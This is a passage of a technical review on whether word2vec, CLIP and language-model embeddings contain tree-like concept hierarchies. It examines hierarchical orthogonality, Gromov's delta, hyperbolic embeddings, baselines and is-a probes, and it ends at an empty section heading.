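# Evidence for and against tree-like hierarchy in trained vision and language embeddings

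## What it means for an embedding to contain a tree

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a trained machine-learning model assigns to a word, an image, a caption or a concept. People usually can't interpret a single number in the list, but the arrangement of the vectors is often meaningful. Words with related meanings tend to get vectors that lie close together. Researchers have reported that the vectors are also arranged like a family tree of categories, with animal above mammal and mammal above dog. They have reported this for word2vec, which learns one vector per word from the words that appear near it in text, and for CLIP, which learns image and text embeddings together by pulling matching pairs close and pushing others apart. They have also reported it for large language models, whose last layer has an unembedding vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) that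 turns the model's internal state into a score for that token. None of these models is trained with the is-a relation (a dog is a mammal) as its target, so any tree their embeddings contain must come from the data, the training objective, or the way researchers take the measurement.

Most comparisons between embeddings use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

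Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so it cannot settle the claims about hierarchy that are about length.

A category needs a vector too. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, distinguish two ways to get one. A researcher can average the embeddings of many pictures of dogs, or can give the model a phrase such as "image of a dog" and use the resulting vector. The choice matters because if the vector for animal is an average over pictures that include all the dog pictures, the vectors for animal and dog will be somewhat similar whatever the model has learned.

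### A taxonomy to measure against

A taxonomy is a set of categories ordered by the is-a relation, as in "a bird is an animal" and "an animal is an organism". Most studies of hierarchy in embeddings take their taxonomy from WordNet, a hand-built database of English word senses with is-a links between them. The more general member of a linked pair is the hypernym and the more specific one is the hyponym. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use a small fragment with organism at the top and plant and animal under it. Flower and tree are under plant, and bird and fish are under animal. The distance between two categories is the number of links on the path between them, so bird is one step from animal, two from fish and four from flower.

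WordNet as a whole is not quite a tree, because a sense can have several hypernyms and a word can have several senses. Nava and Wyart therefore keep only words with a single sense among their candidates, and when a word has more than one possible parent, they choose the one that puts it deepest below the root. Other researchers could reasonably choose differently, so the "known taxonomy" in a study depends partly on who ran it. It is also one ordering among many. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, note that several hierarchies can coexist in the same body of text. For example, text about fish reflects that they are both animals and food.

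### Four claims that go by one name

When a researcher reports that an embedding is hierarchical, the report may mean any of four things.

The claim that an embedding contains a tree may be about distances alone. A set of distances is a tree metric if some tree with weighted branches reproduces every distance as a path length, and Gromov's delta measures how far a set of distances is from being a tree metric. Neither depends on the points' labels, so the tree need not match a known hierarchy such as biological taxonomy.

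Saying that an embedding contains a tree may mean that the groups match a known taxonomy. Nguyen and colleagues define this precisely, requiring the vector for a category to have a higher cosine similarity to each of its descendants than to any concept on another branch. In the organism example, animal must be more similar to bird and to fish than to plant, flower or tree.

The claim that an embedding contains a tree may mean that general concepts lie near some centre and specific ones lie farther out. Nickel and Kiela describe such an arrangement, with the root of the tree at the origin and the leaves near the edge of the space, so that a vector's length gives its level in the hierarchy.

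Or it may be a claim about right angles. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argued that the vector for a general concept is at right angles to the step that leads from it to a more specific one, a property known as hierarchical orthogonality:

v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0

The right angle is between the vector for animal and the step from animal to bird, which adds something new. The vectors for animal and bird are not at right angles to each other because they share a component.

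The four properties are partly dependent. If the right angle is exact, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖v(bird)‖² = ‖v(animal)‖² + ‖v(bird) − v(animal)‖², so the vector for bird must be longer than the vector for animal. Exact right angles therefore place general concepts nearer the origin than the specific ones under them. General concepts can also be nearer the origin without right angles, and we can learn little from either property about whether the groups are correct.

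For example, suppose flower, tree, bird and fish have vectors of length 1, each at right angles to the other three: (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1). Let animal be the average of bird and fish, (0, 0, ½, ½). Then v(animal) · v(bird) and v(animal) · v(animal) are both ½, so v(animal) is exactly at right angles to v(bird) − v(animal). Animal has length 0.71 and bird has length 1, so the more general concept is nearer the origin. The distances between the four leaves also fit a tree exactly, because they all equal √2 and a hub with four equal branches can reproduce them.

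Yet nothing in these four vectors puts bird nearer to fish than to flower. Pair fish with flower and bird with tree, average each pair, and every one of these properties holds just as exactly for the nonsense taxonomy. Even the cosine comparison between a category and its members comes out right, because the category is an average of those members. The construction is a smaller version of one in the LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which sorts the letters a to f into made-up kinds called "bleggs" and "rubes". (The post adds the members' vectors up where the case here averages them. The sum points the same way but is too long, and the parent-to-child right angle is then no longer exact.)

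An embedding can also group the words correctly but meet none of the other conditions. For example, the four leaf words could be at the corners of a rectangle three units long and one unit wide, centred on the origin, with flower and tree at one short end and bird and fish at the other. The word animal could be three units from the origin, beyond bird and fish. Among the four leaf words, bird is then closest to fish and flower to tree, and animal is closer to bird and fish than to flower or tree, by both distance and cosine. But animal is farther from the centre than bird or fish (3 units against about 1.6), and the right angle is gone. The leaf distances do not fit a tree either. On a tree that separates plants from animals, flower-to-bird plus tree-to-fish must equal flower-to-fish plus tree-to-bird, because both sums run over the same branches. On the rectangle, the first sum is 6 and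 the second is about 6.3.

Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves all distances, and therefore any fit to a tree, unchanged. But it changes the embeddings' lengths and can destroy right angles. Claims about centres and right angles, unlike claims about distances, therefore depend on where the researcher puts the origin.

People who design embeddings to be hierarchical treat some of these properties as separate. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) lists one condition that children cluster around their parent, apart from their siblings, and another that the step from parent to child is at right angles to the parent. Nguyen and colleagues object that right-angle conditions miss the basic property of a semantic hierarchy, which is that a concept resembles its descendants more than it resembles unrelated things.

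### Why the arrangement matters to interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what a neural network represents and how it uses those representations, and several of their tools assume that concepts are arranged in a particular way. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that the common autoencoder designs each fit only certain arrangements. Two of the three designs it analysed work when a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest, and the third needs every concept to occupy the same number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments, the autoencoders missed concepts that did not meet these conditions.

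If embeddings contain trees, tools for analysing them can be designed to fit that structure, and some researchers have already done this. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built a sparse autoencoder that extracts concepts one at a time, each accounting for what the previous ones left unexplained. This method favours right angles between levels of a hierarchy. If the right angles seen in language models turned out to be an artefact of measurement, the autoencoder might still describe activations well, but much of the reason for this design would be gone.

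*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds the same habit in many of the papers it reviews. They justify a method by assuming that models represent features as directions, without testing this for the model and layer in question. The survey also stresses that a researcher may be able to read a concept off an embedding even if the model doesn't use that concept to produce its output. A tree in the vectors would therefore be evidence about how the model represents categories, but studying geometry alone can't show that the model uses the tree, which requires an intervention.

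### Hyperbolic space

Much of the talk about trees in embeddings borrows from hyperbolic geometry. Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, which gives it more room than flat space. A circle of radius r has circumference 2πr in the flat plane and 2π sinh r, which grows exponentially, in the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1. At radius 10, the circumferences are about 63 and 69,000. The number of nodes in a regularly branching tree also grows exponentially with depth, so hyperbolic space can fit each new level at the rim without crowding. *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (Katsman and Gilbert, 2024) illustrates the difference with a root and three children, each one step from the root, so that any two children should be 2 apart. In the flat plane, the best arrangement that keeps the children one step from the root puts them √3, or about 1.7, apart, while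 a hyperbolic plane can preserve every distance. Nickel and Kiela used hyperbolic space to embed WordNet's nouns with great success in as few as five dimensions. But they trained that embedding on WordNet's own is-a pairs, so the result measures how well a space can store a tree it is given. It does not measure whether word2vec, CLIP or a language model, which never received those pairs, has arranged its vectors in the same way.

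### What a baseline rules out

A hierarchy score means little without a baseline, which is the score the same computation gives on data that lacks the claimed structure. Different kinds of baseline data rule out different explanations, and a study that passes one comparison may not have tried others.

Random vectors provide a baseline for the geometry that dimension alone produces. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For 2,048 dimensions, the width of the Gemma 2B language model, the standard deviation is about 0.02. Most pairs of random directions are therefore nearly orthogonal, so a cosine close to zero is not unusual by itself.

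To shuffle labels, a researcher keeps the real embeddings and either reassigns their names or scrambles the taxonomy. This preserves any clustering in the vectors and the sizes of the categories, and breaks only the match between position and meaning. However, some shuffles leave part of the hierarchy in place. If a researcher swaps words at random but still draws each child category's list from its parent's list, the two lists still overlap.

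Neither comparison rules out the possibility that training contributed nothing. Testing that requires two more baselines, an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, and the raw input, such as image pixels. Nguyen and colleagues ran all of these comparisons. Their score is the percentage of concepts on other branches that are at least as similar to a category as one of its least similar descendants, so lower is better. A trained CLIP image encoder scored 3%, compared with 33% for the same embeddings with a shuffled hierarchy and 76% for random vectors. The untrained encoder scored 28% and raw pixels 27%, both far below their shuffled values of 57% and 51% respectively, so part of the hierarchy was already present in the photographs.

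Researchers can test the procedure for making category vectors by running it on several nonsense categories, such as one containing toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, an earlier LessWrong post on the right-angle claim, did this with Gemma. If nonsense categories give the same result as animals and plants, the result comes from the procedure or the vector space, not from the categories' meaning.

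The last baseline is a Euclidean model (one that works in ordinary flat space) with the same training objective and equally careful tuning. It is needed to test claims that data "are hyperbolic" because a hyperbolic model fits them well. Nickel and Kiela's original comparison seemed decisive. On a scale where 100 means perfect recovery of WordNet's is-a links, their Euclidean embeddings scored 14 in 50 dimensions and their hyperbolic ones 86. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, reran the experiment with the released code and got 88.9 for Euclidean and 89.3 for hyperbolic. They suspect that the original study had confined the Euclidean vectors to a ball of radius 1, a limit that hyperbolic vectors need in this model but Euclidean ones do not. When they imposed that limit, the Euclidean score fell to 10.6. Hyperbolic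 embeddings do have a real advantage in very few dimensions, scoring 85.6 in five dimensions against 2.7 for Euclidean ones.

Katsman and Gilbert later found a similar error in a widely reused code base for learning on graphs. Two lines of code forced the Euclidean model's features into the unit ball. Removing them raised the link prediction score of a simple Euclidean network from 72.6 to 98.7 out of 100 on a dataset whose graph is a perfect tree, even though the network did not use the graph. So a perfect tree in the data does not guarantee that a hyperbolic model will do better, and when one does, the reason may only be that the Euclidean model was impaired.

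Beating a baseline shows less than is usually assumed. As Lee and colleagues point out about statistical tests of linear representation, rejecting the hypothesis that embeddings are Gaussian does not establish the structure the researcher had in mind. The test rejects only the Gaussian, so every other explanation remains possible, including flat clusters with no levels above them.

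## Testing whether distances fit a tree

Gromov's delta measures how closely a set of distances fits a tree. Much of the case for calling image features, words or language-model tokens "hyperbolic" rests on low delta values, most of which were reported without a suitable baseline.

### Four points at a time

Three points cannot fail the test, because any three distances that obey the triangle inequality fit a star with three branches. Distances of 3, 4 and 5, for example, come from branches of length 1, 2 and 3. The smallest set that can fail has four points. There are three ways to split four points into two pairs, and each gives a sum of two distances:

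d(x,y) + d(z,w)

d(x,z) + d(y,w)

d(x,w) + d(y,z)

On a tree, the two largest sums are equal. In the organism taxonomy, pairing flower with tree and bird with fish gives 2 + 2 = 4. The other two pairings both give 4 + 4 = 8, because both paths in each pairing cross the middle of the tree. The four-point condition requires this equality for every four points, and distances that meet it form a tree metric. *Poincaré Glove* (Țifrea, Bécigneul and Ganea, 2018) computes delta for four points as half the gap between the two largest sums.

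Delta doubles if all the distances double, so it needs a scale. Beylier, Joharinad and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature as a tool for evaluating dimensionality reduction and estimating intrinsic dimension*, point out that every finite set of points has some finite delta. A raw value therefore can't distinguish a tree-like set from one that is merely small. The usual remedy is to divide by the diameter, which is the largest distance in the set:

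relative delta = 2δ / diameter

Relative delta is 0 for an exact tree metric and can't exceed 1. Five small cases show how it behaves.

| Four points | The three sums | Delta | Diameter | Relative delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves of the balanced organism tree | 4, 8, 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Four points, all 1 apart | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corners of a 3-by-1 rectangle | 2, 6, 6.32 | 0.16 | 3.16 | 0.10 |
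| Corners of a unit square | 2, 2, 2.83 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| Four stations on a ring line, one stop apart | 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Four equidistant points score a perfect 0 because they fit a star, which is a tree with no levels or groups. The rectangle's points form two groups, one at each short end, but they score worse.

This happens because delta leaves out the smallest sum, which contains the evidence of grouping. In the organism tree, that sum is 4 less than each of the other two, and this difference is twice the length of the path from plant to animal. For the equidistant points, the difference is 0 because the path between the two groups has length 0.

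The square also has the highest relative delta of any four points in flat space, in any number of dimensions. Suppose both distances in the largest sum equal the diameter D, and call the second-largest sum M. Ptolemy's inequality, which limits the diagonals of a four-sided figure by its sides, then gives D² ≤ M²/2. So M is at least 1.41D, and the gap between the two sums is at most 0.59D. Shorter distances in the largest sum never give a higher relative delta. A relative delta of 1 requires distances measured around something, as on the ring line. For embeddings compared by straight-line distance, relative delta therefore ranges from 0 to 0.59.

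### From four points to a dataset

A thousand points contain about 41 billion sets of four. Worst-case delta is the largest delta among them, and average delta is the mean.

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, estimated the worst case by sampling. They drew 1,000 points, fixed one of them as a base point w, and computed the Gromov product of every two points x and y:

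(x,y)_w = ½ [d(x,w) + d(y,w) − d(x,y)]

On a tree, this is the length that the paths from w to x and from w to y share. The paths from flower to bird and fish share three links, and the formula gives ½(4 + 4 − 2) = 3. If the paths from w to x and z share one stretch, and the paths to z and y share another, then the paths to x and y must share at least the shorter of the two. Delta is the largest amount by which any x, y and z break this rule. Khrulkov and colleagues repeated the calculation on ten samples and averaged the results.

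The shortcut can underestimate delta. A sample may miss the four points in the full dataset that fit a tree worst, and a fixed base point skips every set of four that doesn't include it. Khrulkov and colleagues treat the choice of base point as irrelevant, but in general the delta computed from one base point is only guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the delta computed from all of them.

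Țifrea and colleagues prefer the average, partly because adding or removing one point can change the worst case. They also divide by the mean distance instead of the diameter. Khan, Chlenski and Pe'er combine the worst case and the average in *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025). For each pair of points, they find the third point that breaks the rule most, then average these violations over the pairs and divide by the mean distance.

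These choices can reverse a comparison. For one DNA dataset that Khan and colleagues studied, the worst-case figure was 0.08 and the average was 0.17. An average can't be larger than the maximum of the same numbers, so the reversal must come from the divisors, and the dataset's diameter must be at least twice its mean distance. A few outliers can produce such a large diameter, which makes the worst-case relative delta look small.

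### Image features

Khrulkov and colleagues ran images from four standard datasets through three image-classification networks and measured straight-line distances between the feature vectors. Across the twelve pairings of network and dataset, the worst-case relative delta ranged from 0.17 to 0.26. The same procedure gave 0 for a random tree, 0.18 for points in a two-dimensional hyperbolic disc and 0.97 for points on an ordinary sphere. Because the values for images were much closer to 0 than to 1, the researchers concluded that image datasets are quite strongly hyperbolic and that vision models could benefit from hyperbolic embeddings.

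The reference values make this result look stronger than it is. The sphere can reach 0.97 only because its distances are measured along the surface. With straight-line distances, nothing can score above 0.59, so a result closer to 0 than to 1 was almost guaranteed. The disc and sphere are also two-dimensional, while the image features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. One network's features scored 0.17 on one collection, slightly below the hyperbolic disc, which is odd for points in flat space if the score measures curvature.

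The paper also uses relative delta to choose the curvature −c of a hyperbolic layer, by the formula c = (0.144 / relative delta)². The constant 0.144 is the relative delta of a hyperbolic ball cut off just short of its infinitely distant edge. The formula did not always give the best curvature. For the image datasets it gave c of about 0.33, which worked well, but Khrulkov and colleagues found that 0.05 sometimes worked better. Under the formula, 0.05 corresponds to a relative delta of 0.64, which straight-line distances can't have.

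The study doesn't report the worst-case score for random vectors with the same number of dimensions, or for features from the same networks before training. We would need both to read scores of 0.17 to 0.26 as a sign of hierarchy.

### Word co-occurrence counts

Poincaré GloVe is a hyperbolic version of GloVe, a method that learns word vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. Țifrea and colleagues asked whether the counts themselves were tree-like, using 1.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 189,533 words. Counts measure similarity, so they first had to turn them into distances:

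d(i,j) = h⁻¹( log( XᵢXⱼ / Xᵢⱼ ) )

Here Xᵢⱼ is the number of times words i and j occur in the same window of text, Xᵢ is the total for word i, and h is a function that the researcher chooses. The result depended largely on that choice. With the same counts, twice the average delta, divided by the average distance, was 0.90 when h(x) was log x, 0.08 when it was x, 0.04 when it was x², 0.014 when it was cosh² x and 0.0034 when it was cosh¹⁰ x.

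The inverse of a steep h squeezes large distances together. This makes the distances more nearly equal but keeps their order, so every word keeps its nearest neighbours. For example, if we replace each distance in the unit square by its square root, the diagonal falls from 1.41 to 1.19 and relative delta falls from 0.59 to 0.32. Taking square roots again lowers relative delta to 0.17. These drops don't reflect any hierarchy, because they happen only as the square approaches four equidistant points, which score 0.

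Even with h(x) = x, the ratio depends on the size of the corpus. If every count doubles, XᵢXⱼ/Xᵢⱼ doubles too, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to every distance. All three sums rise by the same amount, so delta doesn't change, but the average distance goes up, so the ratio goes down. In a tree, this lengthens the branch leading to each word and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

Țifrea and colleagues took the low values as a reason to embed words in hyperbolic space, and their best hyperbolic embeddings beat ordinary GloVe on word-similarity tests. Higher powers of cosh generally helped. On a test of rare words, the correlation with human judgements rose from 0.34 with cosh to 0.43 with cosh⁴. But they acknowledge that the gain might come from contracting the distances rather than making the space more hyperbolic. A useful control would scramble which words occur together, keep each word's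 total count, and apply the same h. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the low ratio comes from relations between words.

### What random vectors score

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly equidistant, like the leaves of a star, so they also have a low delta.

If vectors in d dimensions have coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the difference between two vectors has variance 2σ² in each coordinate. The squared distance is therefore close to 2dσ², and the distance is close to σ√(2d). Individual distances differ from that value by about σ, however large d is. With 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the distances are about 39σ, give or take σ.

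Next comes the gap between the sums. A distance may be longer than usual because one of its vectors is long, or because the two vectors point away from each other. The first effect cancels almost entirely, because each vector appears exactly once in each of the three sums. The second effect depends on the dot products between vectors. It makes the three sums vary roughly independently, each with standard deviation σ. The expected gap between the largest and the middle of three such values is about 0.85σ. Therefore

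average relative delta ≈ 0.85σ / (σ√(2d)) ≈ 0.6 / √d

This gives estimates of 0.06 for 100 dimensions, 0.02 for 768 and 0.01 for 4,096. Dividing by the diameter instead of the typical distance would make them slightly lower.

These figures also apply only to the average. The worst case for the same vectors is several times larger, because it is the largest of billions of gaps. The 0.02 is an average and the 0.17 to 0.26 for image features is a worst case, so comparing them does not show that the features are less tree-like than noise.

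Trained embeddings rarely spread evenly over all their dimensions. If their variances in different directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the d in the formula becomes an effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)² / Σλ², as long as that number is fairly large. This effective number equals d when all variances are equal and falls when a few directions dominate. An embedding with 768 coordinates but only 50 effective dimensions would score about 0.08 even with no hierarchy. A good random baseline must therefore match the embeddings' covariance as well as their number of coordinates.

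### Token embeddings in language models

A language model first converts each input token into a vector called a token embedding. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, reported that these vectors are highly hyperbolic, and used this to motivate HypLoRA, which fine-tunes language models with hyperbolic operations. A third-party summary of the paper on Papernotes gives deltas of 0.06 to 0.12 for the embeddings, compared with 0.99 for a sphere and 0.62 for random graphs.

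Khan and colleagues classify the language-model values as worst-case deltas and object that the disc and sphere used to calibrate them have far fewer dimensions than the embeddings. The random graphs don't solve this problem, since their distances are path lengths in a network rather than straight-line distances between vectors. A suitable baseline would be Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the token embeddings, scored with the same procedure and sample size. The estimate of 0.6/√d can't replace this baseline because it applies to average deltas rather than worst-case ones.

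Yang and colleagues also found that frequent tokens lie near the origin and rare ones lie farther out. But frequency is a poor guide to generality. Their examples of frequent tokens, "the" and "that", are not broader categories that include their rarer examples, "apple" and "dog". *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, nevertheless repeats the two findings together as a sign of latent tree structure.

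Varied vector lengths and a low delta together also don't show that embeddings form a tree with levels. Suppose the vectors for "the", "that", "apple" and "dog" have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 and are all at right angles to one another, so no two words share anything. By Pythagoras, the distance from "apple" to "dog" is 5, which is the diameter. The three sums are 7.24, 7.63 and 7.73, so relative delta is 0.02. An arrangement with no categories can therefore have short vectors for frequent tokens, long vectors for rare ones and a delta near 0. Real token embeddings may well contain more structure than this.

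### A baseline with the right number of dimensions

The genome study includes a comparison that the image and word studies lack. Khan and colleagues work with DNA, but delta doesn't depend on what the points represent. They first measured delta for random points drawn from flat, spherical and hyperbolic spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Both the worst-case and the average delta fell as the number of dimensions rose, at every curvature they tried, an effect they call "emergent hyperbolicity". Delta was as much as 0.2 lower in hyperbolic spaces with 200 to 1,000 dimensions than in the hyperbolic plane, and the drop was larger still in flat and spherical spaces. A drop of 0.2 is comparable to the full delta values reported for image features.

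They then trained ordinary Euclidean networks to classify DNA sequences and computed the worst-case relative delta of the final-layer embeddings for each dataset. The values ranged from 0.08 to 0.50, so by the usual reading all the datasets looked tree-like. However, 25 of the 43 datasets had significantly lower deltas than Gaussian vectors with the same number of dimensions.

The 25 results are better evidence than a raw score, but they have weaknesses. A sample of 1,000 points yields hundreds of thousands of delta values that share points, so a difference can be statistically significant but small. The Gaussian vectors match the embeddings' number of dimensions but not their covariance. This matters because points on a straight line fit a tree exactly, even though that tree has no branches. Most of the networks had only two classes to tell apart, which may push their embeddings towards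 a line and could lower delta without any evolutionary tree. Embeddings from an untrained network, and Gaussian vectors with a matching covariance, would help to separate these explanations.

Of three pretrained DNA language models, two had lower deltas than the Gaussian baseline and the third had higher ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the third model's larger number of dimensions may be responsible. But more dimensions lower the Gaussian baseline, so this explanation works only if the model's embeddings use a small part of their space.

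Delta also only weakly predicted whether hyperbolic geometry would help. Across the datasets, the correlation between worst-case delta and the advantage of a hyperbolic network was −0.35 for one design and −0.21 for another.

### Curvature that the researcher adds

Some studies compute delta after moving the embeddings into hyperbolic space. Madan, Pujol Vidal and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations*, using models that divide a scene into regions and assign each region a vector, called a slot. Without changing the trained models, they mapped the slots into hyperbolic spaces with curvature −0.2, −0.5 and −1 and measured distances there. For slots from 300 videos, the worst-case relative delta fell towards 0 as the curvature became more negative.

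The slots were the same at every step, so the fall must come from the map. A square with its corners 1.2 from the origin, about the average length of the slot vectors in that model, shows the effect. Its relative delta is 0.59 in flat space. After the same map it is 0.55 at curvature −0.2, 0.51 at −0.5 and 0.45 at −1, and it would be 0.12 at −25. As the curvature grows stronger, the shortest route between two corners bends towards the origin until it is hardly shorter than the route through the origin, so the distances approach those of a star-shaped tree centred there.

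Madan and colleagues caution that the trend may partly reflect the target geometry, and call their result preliminary. Another of their experiments gives a stronger reason for doubt. They split each scene into a few coarse regions and then into more, finer ones, and defined the parent of a fine region as the coarse region that contains most of it. In flat space, the nearest coarse slot was the true parent 72.4% of the time when the number of regions went from 7 to 11. At curvature −1, this fell to 69.3%, even though the distances had become more tree-like by delta. The study lacks a simple control, which would put random vectors with the same lengths as the slots through the same map.

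### Levels and names

None of the published values for image features, word counts, token embeddings or slots is evidence of hierarchical levels. The genome results show that some trained embeddings are closer to a tree metric than Gaussian vectors of the same dimension, but points arranged in a star or a line would also be closer.

We could remove part of the problem by dividing the gap between the two largest sums by the gap between the largest and the smallest, instead of by the diameter. This ratio is 0 for the organism tree, 0.08 for the rectangle and 1 for the square. It is undefined for four equidistant points, which seems right, since there is no grouping to assess. For Gaussian vectors, the same approximation that gave 0.6/√d gives an average ratio of one half, whether there are 100 dimensions or 4,000, so a low value would not come from dimension alone. A low value still wouldn't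 establish several levels of grouping, because tight clusters that are all equally far from one another would give 0 with only one level.

No version of delta uses labels, so shuffling them can't serve as a baseline. Testing whether "mammal" is above "dog" in the hierarchy requires labelled pairs.

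## Predicting is-a relations from word vectors and language-model activations

With labelled pairs, researchers can test whether the vector for "dog" leads to the vector for "mammal". They collect known is-a pairs, often from WordNet, and set some aside for testing. On the remaining pairs they fit a linear map, a matrix that turns the specific word's vector into something as close as possible to the general word's vector. If x is the vector for "dog" and y the vector for "mammal", they choose the matrix M that minimises the average of

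‖Mx − y‖²

over the training pairs. Then they apply M to the specific words in the test pairs and check whether the results land near the right general words. Researchers call a map like this, trained to read information out of a model's vectors, a probe.

Fu, Guo and colleagues did this for Chinese words in *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings* (2014). They found that the step from hyponym to hypernym was similar for different animals but different for people's occupations. One matrix could not fit both well, so they grouped pairs with similar steps and fitted a matrix to each group. They counted a new pair as an is-a pair if Mx fell within a set distance of y. Their F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed pairs, was about 74 out of 100.

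### Typical hypernyms

Levy, Remus and colleagues questioned results of this kind in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015). They studied classifiers that take the vectors of two words and predict whether the first is a kind of the second. Classifiers that received only the second word's vector did nearly as well as those that received both. Words such as "animal" are typical hypernyms, and a classifier can score well by learning which words these are, without comparing the two words in a pair.

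Suppose the true training pairs are dog–animal, cat–animal, oak–plant and tulip–plant, and the false ones are dog–tulip and oak–cat. The rule "answer yes if the second word is animal or plant" fits all six.

| Test pair | Correct answer | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| horse–animal | yes | yes |
| horse–tulip | no | no |
| violin–instrument | yes | no |
| violin–scarf | no | no |
| tulip–animal | no | yes |

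If researchers split the data at random by pair, the test set will mostly contain pairs like horse–animal and horse–tulip, which the rule all gets right. If they split by word, so that no word appears in both the training and test sets, the test set will contain pairs like violin–instrument and violin–scarf. The rule answers no to both, so it does no better than guessing.

Splitting the training and test data by word doesn't entirely remove the problem. General words may share a property, such as high frequency, and a classifier that detects it could accept violin–instrument even if "instrument" was not in its training data. It would also accept violin–vehicle. The test therefore needs mismatched pairs such as violin–vehicle and tulip–animal, and Levy and colleagues found that classifiers accepted many such pairs.

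The maps of Fu and colleagues use the first word, but they can succeed for a similar reason. If the second word of every training pair is "animal" or "plant", the matrix only has to map animals close to one vector and plants close to the other. It will then work for an unseen animal whose vector lies near those of other animals. This would show that the embedding groups animals together, which it could do without any levels of hierarchy.

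### Parent categories in hidden states

Each layer of a language model gives every token a new vector, called a hidden state. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for parent categories in these states. Using hidden states let them include names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, which Park and colleagues' concept vectors can't represent because they come from the unembedding vectors of single tokens.

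The researchers tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on hierarchies of locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. The location hierarchy has 27,971 places at the bottom, with countries, regions and continents above them. The lowest levels for people, organisations and organisms have between 224 and 461 entries. The location results concern part-of relations, not is-a relations (Osaka is part of Japan, not a kind of Japan). The researchers kept only the examples for which a model picked the right parent in a multiple-choice question, so the scores describe how models represent facts they can already produce.

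Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, or LHE, starts from the model's own computation. For Osaka and Japan, it takes the hidden state at the last token of "Osaka" in one layer and the average hidden state for "Japan" in a later layer. It then measures how much each number in the later state changes when each number in the earlier state changes slightly. The average of these rates over eight examples is a matrix W, which gives a linear approximation of the step from child to parent:

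parent state ≈ W × child state + b

Here b is a constant vector. Sakata and colleagues invert the approximation to turn the hidden state for "Japan" into a direction in the space of child states. To classify Osaka, they take the dot product of its hidden state with each candidate country's direction and choose the country with the largest result. They repeat this with a separate W for each domain and each level, such as city to country and country to region.

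The backward step keeps only some of the dimensions in W, and scores were highest when it kept about 150 to 250 of the models' 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. For Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues used child states from layer 12 of 32, parent states from layer 21, and 160 dimensions. They searched for the settings that gave the best results, so the scores may be slightly too high if the search used the test examples.

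They split each hierarchy near the top. For locations, they computed W from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. This is stricter than holding out individual words, because the countries and regions in the test were also excluded when computing W. Japan can still be a candidate because its direction comes from the model's hidden state for the name.

Sakata and colleagues compared LHE with a support vector machine (SVM, a standard linear classifier) and with a method that uses the average of the children's hidden states as the parent's direction. An SVM can't predict a category that is missing from its training data, so they added some of the test data to it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how often editing the hidden states made the model favour a different parent.

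| Domain | LHE accuracy | SVM accuracy | Averaging accuracy | LHE edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

On the examples that all four models answered correctly, LHE's accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.98. It was not higher for larger models. For organisms, it was 0.90 with the smallest model and 0.80 with the largest.

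LHE beat the SVM even though the SVM had access to test data, so it is a good way to read parents out of hidden states. But both comparisons use the same trained models and the same correct labels. Sakata and colleagues report no accuracy for shuffled parents or for an untrained network, so we don't know how much of LHE's accuracy comes from the names alone. For example, one of their research topics, "Information Retrieval and Search Behavior", belongs to "Information Systems", and the shared word could help even in a network that has learned nothing about either field.

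### Editing the parent

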